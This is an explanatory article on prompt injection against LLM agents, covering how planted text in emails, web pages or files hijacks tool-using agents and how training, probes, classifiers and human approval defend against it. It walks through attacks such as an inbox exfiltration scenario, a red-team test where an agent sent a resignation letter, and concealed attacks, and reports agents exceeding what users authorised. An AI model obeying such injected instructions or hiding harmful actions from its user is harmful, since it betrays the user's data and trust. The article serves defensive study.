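# Prompt injection attacks on LLM agents and their role in security testing

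## What is prompt injection, and what changes when the model is an agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker puts an instruction into text that the model should treat as data, such as a web page it has to summarise or an email it has to sort. When the attack works, the model follows the instruction as if it came from someone entitled to give it. If the software can only write replies, the damage is usually limited to a wrong or embarrassing reply. An LLM agent can do more harm because it carries out a task by calling tools (a browser, a mailbox, a command line) and reading what they return. An agent that follows an injected instruction can send a message, delete a file or spend money.

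Researchers have discussed the weakness in public since September 2022, and nobody has fixed it. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web.

### One sequence of text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for words and pieces of words. Anything the developer of a product wants the model to consider has to go into that sequence. It normally opens with the system prompt, which is standing instructions that the developer wrote and the user rarely sees. After that come the conversation so far, the user's request, and any documents the software has fetched.

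Developers separate these parts with role tags, short markers that show where each part begins, such as the user's turn or a tool's output. The tags are also meant to rank the parts by authority. In the scheme described in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as a command. Role tags are a weaker safeguard than an operating system's file permissions, which are enforced by fixed rules. A tag is just more tokens in the sequence, and the model follows the ranking only as far as training has taught it to.

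Conventional programs avoid the problem by taking different kinds of input through separate interfaces. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, that agents instead hold everything in a single context memory.

### The agent loop

An agent is a model plus a fairly simple program that runs it over and over. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

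1. The program assembles a prompt as a list of items. Each item in the initial list has a role, and the roles rank in the order system, developer, user, assistant (the last being the model's own earlier messages).
2. A server turns the list into one token sequence and runs the model on it.
3. The model produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call.
4. If it requests a tool call, the program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt.
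5. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first outputs a request to run a command that prints the file. The program runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt before the model produces anything else. When people say that an agent "reads" a file and "decides" what to do next, they mean only that new text enters the prompt and the model computes the next tool call from the whole prompt.

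In a plain chat, the developer, the user and the model write nearly all of the prompt. According to Bolin, an agent's loop can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each one adds text that anyone could have written. After twenty web pages, the user's request is a small part of the prompt. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a sentence added at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space.

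Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool output as untrusted because the agent's makers do not control the environment it comes from. Reference databases and training data fall in between, because most researchers trust them but some attacks go through them. A prompt injection succeeds when untrusted text affects the agent as trusted text would.

### Direct and indirect injection

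In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model, for instance by typing an instruction into a company's chatbot to override the company's own instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in material that the agent later reads for someone else. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and adds that the victim of an indirect attack is often the system's own user.

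The direct form of prompt injection came first. The American startup Preamble found that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would follow instructions hidden in text it was supposed to classify, and reported this privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September. The next day its co-founder Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022).

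The attack was already public by then. On 11 September, the data scientist Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he told GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to do something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the passage. It still did so after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

The independent researcher Simon Willison popularized the name "prompt injection" a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), though a Twitter user had used the phrase in May. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds a database command by joining its own code to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types code can get the database to run it. The fix is to send the code and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for something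 similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models work.

The first public target of prompt injection was a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup had set up to answer any tweet about remote work. Within days, strangers got it to disclose its instructions and threaten the president. The results were more funny than harmful, and in all these cases the attacker was still the person talking to the model.

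In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect injection, in which someone other than the user prompts the model through content it reads. They showed it working on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat had a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read the page a user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when they were invisible to the user. Greshake and colleagues also described attackers emailing instructions to a mail assistant, or leaving them in public code for a programming assistant to pick up. A mail assistant that could both read and send email could even spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. They noted that the attack required little skill or money compared with earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost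 no knowledge of the model.

Research has since shifted toward indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 deal with indirect injection and 17 with direct injection.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model into producing forbidden output, such as instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) objected to this confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

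The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters because they need different defences. Developers counter jailbreaks mainly by training a model to refuse certain content. That training doesn't stop an assistant from obeying an email that asks it to forward some messages, because the request is an ordinary one and is wrong only because it didn't come from the user.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. A user who overrides a developer's system prompt to get forbidden output is carrying out a direct injection and a jailbreak at once. Ye and colleagues count chat jailbreaks as injections when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, and treat jailbreaking in general as the broader category. NIST notes that a third party who plants text in a document can also use jailbreak techniques to get the model to follow the planted instruction.

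The term "prompt injection" has no settled definition. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the attack as "instructions placed in external content" to make a model do something the user did not ask for. Willison coined the term for Goodside's demonstrations, which would hardly count under that definition. Anyone comparing two claims about prompt injection should check which definition each one uses.

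### An inbox, step by step

The standard example is an email assistant. Willison (2025) describes an imaginary one called Marvin in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Prompt injections*, an agent asked to answer emails that arrived overnight ends up sharing the user's bank statements.

Suppose a user asks such an assistant to summarise this morning's inbox. The model requests the unread messages, and the mail software returns twelve. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth is from a stranger and contains an instruction to find private messages on a certain subject and forward them to an outside address. All twelve enter the prompt as tool output. The model should write a summary next, but if the injection works, it first requests a search of the mailbox and then asks for the results to be sent to the stranger. The mail software carries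 out both requests because they come from the user's assistant, with the user's access. The model then writes the summary, and the user may notice nothing.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and choice of tools | The developer |
| Request for a summary | The user |
| Text of the twelve messages | Twelve senders, one of them the attacker |
| Choice of the next tool call | The model, working from all of the above |
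| Searching and forwarding | The mail software, using the user's access |
| The address that receives the mail | The attacker |

The attacker here controls only one email that the agent will read, and anybody can send an email. He has no password, has not broken into any system, and cannot see the system prompt. He learns whether the attack worked only if the mail arrives.

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in June 2025. An attacker could extract data by sending a single crafted email, without the user clicking on anything.

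### More tools, higher stakes

In 2022, Goodside's attack on a translation prompt could do no more than spoil the translation. Models still have much the same weakness today, but the software around them can do far more. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, views pages, clicks and types just as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that this usefulness makes the agent a more valuable target. In July 2026 Google shipped an agent for its Chrome browser that books travel and fills in forms without supervision. Rijo reports that Google gave no technical detail about its protections against injection when it extended the capability to 160 countries, excluding the European Union and the United Kingdom.

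An agent like this may have access to a logged-in session, a mailbox and a means of payment, and it reads pages written by strangers, some of whom want data while others just want to sell something. In a June 2026 benchmark for shopping agents called StakeBench, which Rijo also describes, researchers changed only a product's picture, and the share of runs in which the agent chose that product rose from 10% to 76.67%. In such a case, the shopper may get an acceptable product and never learn that anyone interfered.

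The wording of the user's request also affects the risk. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said at the launch of Atlas that asking the agent to put ingredients in a shopping cart is generally safer than telling it to go through the user's email and do whatever is needed. Willison (2025) quotes this advice in *Prompt injection* and objects that it leaves security decisions to the people least able to make them.

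### Guardrails and how people test them

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep an agent within its permitted behaviour, such as training the model to ignore planted instructions or filtering incoming text. Other guardrails sit outside the model. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes agents that often ask for the user's approval before sending an email or completing a purchase. In the inbox example, that step would come between the model's request to forward the messages and the mail software acting on it. Guardrails do not always activate when they should. Atlas has a "Watch Mode" that is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away, but when Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's website in October 2025, the agent kept running on both sites.

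A guardrail can only be judged against a particular kind of attacker. A threat model states what that attacker knows, controls and wants. The stranger in the inbox example knows an email address, controls the text of one message and wants private mail. Other studies assume a much better-equipped attacker. In 9 of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the attacker can inspect the model's internals, and in the other 28 he can only observe the system's behaviour from outside. A defence that fails against an attacker who can inspect the model's internals may still hold against the stranger.

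The usual measure is the attack success rate, which has two easily confused definitions: the share of attempts that succeed, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If testers try ten scenarios ten times each and succeed exactly once in every scenario, the rate is 10% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

Many such figures come from red-teaming, authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In one OpenAI test of Atlas, described by eWeek, testers planted an email in the user's inbox, and the agent came across it during a routine task. Instead of drafting an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the next version of Atlas against such attacks.

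## Why do an agent's guardrails fail to stop injected instructions?

A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers try to add one by training the model, screening its input, checking its planned actions, and asking a person to approve risky steps. All four measures sometimes fail. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to a difference between language models and databases.

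### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack, because nothing a visitor types can become a command. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, though better defaults spread only after a decade of data leaks.

For prompt injection, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV instructing the model to approve him. The model processes the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's in the same way. Marking where the CV begins and ends makes an attack harder but doesn't change that. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

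Even cleanly separating instructions from data would not be enough for many agents, because their users want them to act on what they read. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no disguised command. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and a defence that stops it from relying on anything in the email will also block refunds for employees whose approval is genuine.

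David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps not to use a language model at all where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Chu (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers. Chu traced every surveyed attack on an agent's use of tools to misplaced trust in a source, but classified the papers without a second reader, so the finding depends on one person's judgment.

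### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers train models to prioritize instructions by the role they come from, a ranking that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks tool output lowest, below the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule out formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from the highest down. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

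Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response lies in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower role's instructions only when they don't conflict with a higher role's. If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model follows the system prompt.

This rule, read literally, leaves a gap for agents. A user who asks for a summary of his inbox hasn't forbidden the assistant to forward mail, so an injected request to forward it doesn't conflict with anything he said. The model also has to learn that tool output has no authority to request an action, even one that nobody has ruled out.

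Guo and colleagues at OpenAI teach the ranking by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it follows the higher-priority instruction. Each exercise has a high-priority instruction that a short program can check, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", and a slot for a conflicting message from a lower role. A second model writes that message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it until the second model stops or runs out of tries. Because a model could score well on many of these exercises by refusing everything, they also include harmless requests that look forbidden and count refusals of them as failures.

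The training worked fairly well. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-priority instruction 63.8% of the time before training and 88.2% after. In ordinary chat, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Attacks that succeed almost 12% of the time are still a threat, and the reasons for the remaining failures are only partly understood.

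*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides following a ranking of instructions by source into three steps. The model must identify its instructions and their sources, resolve any conflict in favour of the higher-ranked source, and then act on the result in its reply or tool call. In tests, three reasoning models failed at different steps depending on the model, task and prompt length, so a single fix is unlikely to address all the failures. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points to the second step, where a model can internally give too much weight to the lower-priority request.

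Ye and colleagues found a more basic failure in how models identify where text came from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a small classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier scored text in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that marked it as a user's message.

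The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the speaker to 70% where it measured the most.

This finding matters for how far training can generalise. If a model ignores an injected instruction because it recognises the text as tool output, the wording of the attack makes no difference, but if it does so because the instruction resembles attacks from training, a new kind of attack can get through. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on resemblance. Some of their evidence is indirect, such as the fact that people often break models that score almost perfectly on fixed tests.

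Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that training a model against injections can make it worse at judging what its user has authorised. They compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version of it with extra training against injections. The user had asked only for a summary of some emails, so the assistant should not have replied to any of them. The emails either invited an automatic reply or claimed that someone had already authorised one. Llama replied to 49.8% of the inviting emails and 54.0% of those that claimed authorisation, while SecAlign replied to 85.1% and 88.2%.

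Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier contest. SecAlign's training seems to help against recognisable attacks but do harm in cases that call for judgement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have rested on the simpler assumption that external content never justifies an action, while the system prompt in their test allowed action when appropriate.

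The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers fix the role labels when they train the model. An email from the user's manager and an email from a stranger are both labeled as tool output and get the same rank, though a human assistant would treat them differently.

### Probes on incoming content

A prompt injection probe checks content for attacks before the agent reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that scans files, web pages and command output before they enter the prompt. When a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still gets the content, but a real attack also reaches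 the model, which may follow it despite the warning.

A probe can catch an obvious injection, such as a web page that openly tells the agent to disregard its user, but it has much more trouble with ordinary-looking text. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. It says filters usually miss well-developed attacks of this kind because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

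Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which claimed an authorisation in one version but not in the other. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen email with the claim a higher score than a randomly chosen email without it. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, while guessing would score 0.5.

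The test was hard by design, because Meta had built the detectors to look for the usual vocabulary of an injection and neither version contained it. Somebody could train a detector to flag every claim of authorisation, but it would also flag the true claims, because the email alone doesn't show whether the user gave permission.

### Classifiers on outgoing tool calls

Anthropic's other automatic check in Claude Code is a classifier, a language model that reviews each risky tool call before it runs. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent has read, so injected text never reaches the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because an agent that has gone wrong might argue persuasively for its next step.

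Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside server. The classifier doesn't see the file, but the call still looks wrong because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent there.

The check runs in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, the classifier reasons about the call at more length. This second stage clears many harmless actions that the filter flagged, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

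| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions are those in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user wanted, so the 17% is weak evidence about injection. It is also a rough figure, because there were only 52 overeager cases. The data leaks are closer to what an attacker would try.

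In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

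The classifier also loses useful evidence when it cannot see what the agent has read. If the agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Some actions skip the classifier, including edits to files inside the project. Anthropic allows these edits because the user can review them later in the version history, but this safeguard works only if the user does so.

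A harmful tool call may also look routine. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest with 41 scenarios in which the attacker's goal fitted the agent's task. In one, the attacker wants an assistant that is checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read. Mail assistants often mark messages as read, so a classifier that sees only the call has little evidence that it is harmful.

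Guardrails miss somewhat fewer attacks when they have more context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a UK safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

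### Human approval

The last of the four options is to ask the user, who knows what he asked for, while the probe and the classifier can only infer it. In practice, people stop checking the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%).

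Anthropic was studying a product it wanted to make the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own files would probably do better, but they would have to do much better to match the classifier. The decline over a session is consistent with what one would expect of anyone approving dozens of requests in a row.

Approval seems to work better when users are asked less often and about more substantial decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. OpenAI follows a similar principle with Safe Url, a ChatGPT safeguard meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. This gives the user something specific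 to judge, but they can still make the wrong decision.

### When a false claim looks the same as a true one

Better engineering could improve all these measures, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that it cannot perfect them, at least for an agent that acts on its own. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. A norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may flow, such as consent.

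Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can succeed by lying about one of these items, such as by giving a false sender or a false claim of consent, if the lie would make the action proper if it were true. The attacker can also leave the facts alone and argue that the action serves the user's interests. The researchers' automated attacker, which revised its emails after each failure, got an email assistant to send unauthorised mail in 96.7% of scenarios.

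Suppose an agent sees identical evidence in two situations. In one, the requested action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the evidence, and the agent can't verify anything that would reveal the attack. Because the agent can't distinguish the two situations, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, and no amount of training or intelligence changes the sum. For example, an agent that acts on such requests 90% of the time lets through 90% of the attacks and blocks 10% of the legitimate requests.

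The conclusion follows if such a pair of situations exists, but how often one does is disputed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem does not settle the frequency, because that depends on what the agent can verify. A cryptographic signature can prove who sent an email, an expense system can confirm that a manager approved a refund, and the agent can always ask its user. Each check removes some of the ambiguous cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian still expect ambiguity to become more common as agents take on longer and more open-ended work, which is plausible but remains a forecast.

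Their own experiments suggest that much of the ambiguity is avoidable. In 100 scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's email combined a request that the user had authorised with one that he hadn't, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of scenarios, the newer GPT-5.4 in 34%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a one-line rule that external messages needed his approval, the figure dropped to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The drawback is that the agent has to ask the user whenever a message needs to go outside.

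### What the Defense Trilemma proves

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit of another sort. It concerns wrappers, defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. A wrapper is a function D that turns a prompt x into another prompt, D(x). A second function, f, scores how far the model's behaviour on a prompt departs from what is acceptable, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. One would like a wrapper to have three properties:

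- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- Completeness: the result is always safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three if f is also continuous, both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece).

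As a prompt changes gradually from safe to unsafe, its score rises to τ. The wrapper leaves every prompt that scores below τ unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt unchanged when the score first reaches τ. That prompt still scores τ after wrapping, rather than below it, so the wrapper is incomplete.

The prompt in this proof is only borderline. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues further assume that there are limits on how quickly f and D can change, and that in some region near the borderline the danger rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it. They checked the theory in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the mathematics is sound, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions describe real software.

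Some of these assumptions are doubtful. Text consists of separate tokens, so one prompt does not obviously change continuously into another. Bhatt and colleagues respond with a version of the result for finite sets of prompts, but its conclusion is much weaker. It shows that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces an attack with a harmless message does this, and nobody would consider it a defect.

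The theorem also doesn't cover most of what protects an agent in practice. Bhatt and colleagues list exclusions such as safety training, architectural changes, hard blocklists, output filters and human review. Anthropic's tool-call classifier falls outside the theorem because it works on the agent's actions and blocks some of them. The theorem may not apply even to a wrapper if the model behind it is good enough. In Bhatt and colleagues' data, GPT-5-Mini never scored above the threshold of 0.5, so there were no unsafe prompts for the theorem to apply to.

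Bhatt and colleagues conclude that engineers should manage the risk instead of trying to eliminate it, for instance by making sure the model behaves harmlessly in borderline cases. That advice is sound, but it does not depend on the theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is more troubling for agents because it does not depend on assumptions about the geometry of prompts and applies to any guardrail that lacks the information to distinguish an honest request from a forged one.

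### The case for imperfect guardrails

Security has rarely depended on perfect defences. A lock is worth having if it makes burglary slow and risky enough, and Anthropic makes the same case for its classifier, which "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". On this view, the improvement in defences so far matters more than the arguments that a perfect defence is impossible.

Besides the gains that Guo and colleagues measured, *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason about which instructions take priority cut attack success rates by up to 20 percentage points. OpenAI now trains against an automated attacker, which it says made GPT-5.6 "much more robust to prompt injections" (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) adds that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, so these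 tests can no longer tell good models from better ones. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, though the attacks had been tuned on an older model.

Layers of defence also strengthen each other. Getting a harmful command past both of Claude Code's automatic checks is much harder than beating either alone, because the attacker's text has to avoid being flagged by the probe and also make the agent produce a call that looks proper to a classifier that never receives the text. The Decoder reports that OpenAI concedes firm guarantees are "challenging" but expects that finding attacks and fixing them quickly will reduce the real-world risk over time. OpenAI says it aims to patch exploits in its Atlas browser before anyone uses them in real attacks.

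Whether guardrails that sometimes fail are good enough depends on the agent. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Unlike a stranger, the attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action they were after. The lower figure might be acceptable for an assistant that reads a few web pages a day. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that a busy agent may process thousands of external inputs daily, which makes even a low rate a serious risk. An attacker can also keep trying. Guardrails are therefore worth having, but an organisation still has to decide how much to entrust to them.

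Parameterised queries stop an SQL injection attack whether or not anyone has seen it before. Fixing prompt injection attacks one by one gives no such assurance about the next one, and neither do good scores on known attacks. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that Atlas's agent mode "expands the security threat surface", so the defences have to improve while the number of things to defend keeps growing.

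### Attacks that the user never sees

Somebody also has to notice an attack before it can be fixed. Dziemian and colleagues call an attack concealed if the agent carries out the harmful action and its final answer gives the user no clue that anything went wrong. In the deadline scenario, the agent marks the message as read, leaves it out of the summary and reports on the other emails as usual. The user has no reason to look further and misses the deadline.

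In principle, the user could check what the agent did, since most agents keep a record of their tool calls and some show their reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. A user who asks a mail assistant for a summary also does so to avoid reading everything himself.

The contest usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of the attack. Among the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, agents carried out the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, and the final answer was also clean in 24% to 46% of those cases. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, the figures were about 16% and 53%. The headline success rates therefore understate how often agents did what the attacker wanted,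 because they exclude most of the cases in which the final answer revealed the attack.

A user who sees signs of an attack in the agent's answer can change a password, cancel a payment or tell the developer, though the attack may still do damage. When the attack is concealed, the user doesn't know to respond, and the attacker can use the same method on the next person.

A model can also resist an attack without warning the user. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told their two assistants to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, the original Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. Neither obeyed the injections, so the two models would score equally well on a test that counts only harmful actions, even though SecAlign left its user unaware of nearly half the attacks.

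David C recommends keeping records that software and security staff can search, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine his method before it works, and his early attempts may show up as failed tool calls.

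## How does an injection become privilege escalation, and what contains it?

An attacker who gets an instruction past an agent's guardrails can make the agent act for him with someone else's credentials, even though he has none of his own. The damage depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do, which its owner can limit without having to detect attacks.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

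The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*. The essay tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. He had no right to access that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than his, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

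Hardy finds that having the compiler check the file name would not have worked. Customers sometimes had good reason to name files in other directories, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and somebody would have had to update the check for every new file. He concludes that the problem arose because the compiler had permissions from both the operators and the customer, and no way to specify which one to use.

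Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of the file's name. He would have no capability for the billing file, so he could not pass one on.

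The email assistant from the inbox example is in much the same position as the compiler. It has all of the user's rights over the mailbox, so when it obeys the stranger, who has none, the stranger benefits from those rights even though no access check has failed.

A language model is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which authority to use for each. An agent that could choose between its user's authority and a stranger's would still have to work out whose request it was carrying out, and a successful injection makes it get that wrong.

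An agent can also become a confused deputy without any injected text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes Manifold Security's research on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click by the user and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. Better training of the model would not have helped, because the software around it had accepted a request from the wrong party.

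### Borrowed rights and new ones

In the inbox example, the assistant never exceeds its permissions, but the stranger goes from no access to the user's full access. This is privilege escalation for him, yet an administrator who looks only at the user's account would see nothing unusual.

An injection can also give an agent powers that its user withheld. Suppose a coding agent may edit files freely but must ask before it runs a command. If injected text gets the agent past that restriction, the attacker can run commands without the user's approval, which is a particularly valuable power. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the coding agent Devin and on Anthropic's computer-use agent in which the injection served only to run code. Ordinary malware then carried out the rest of the attack without needing the model.

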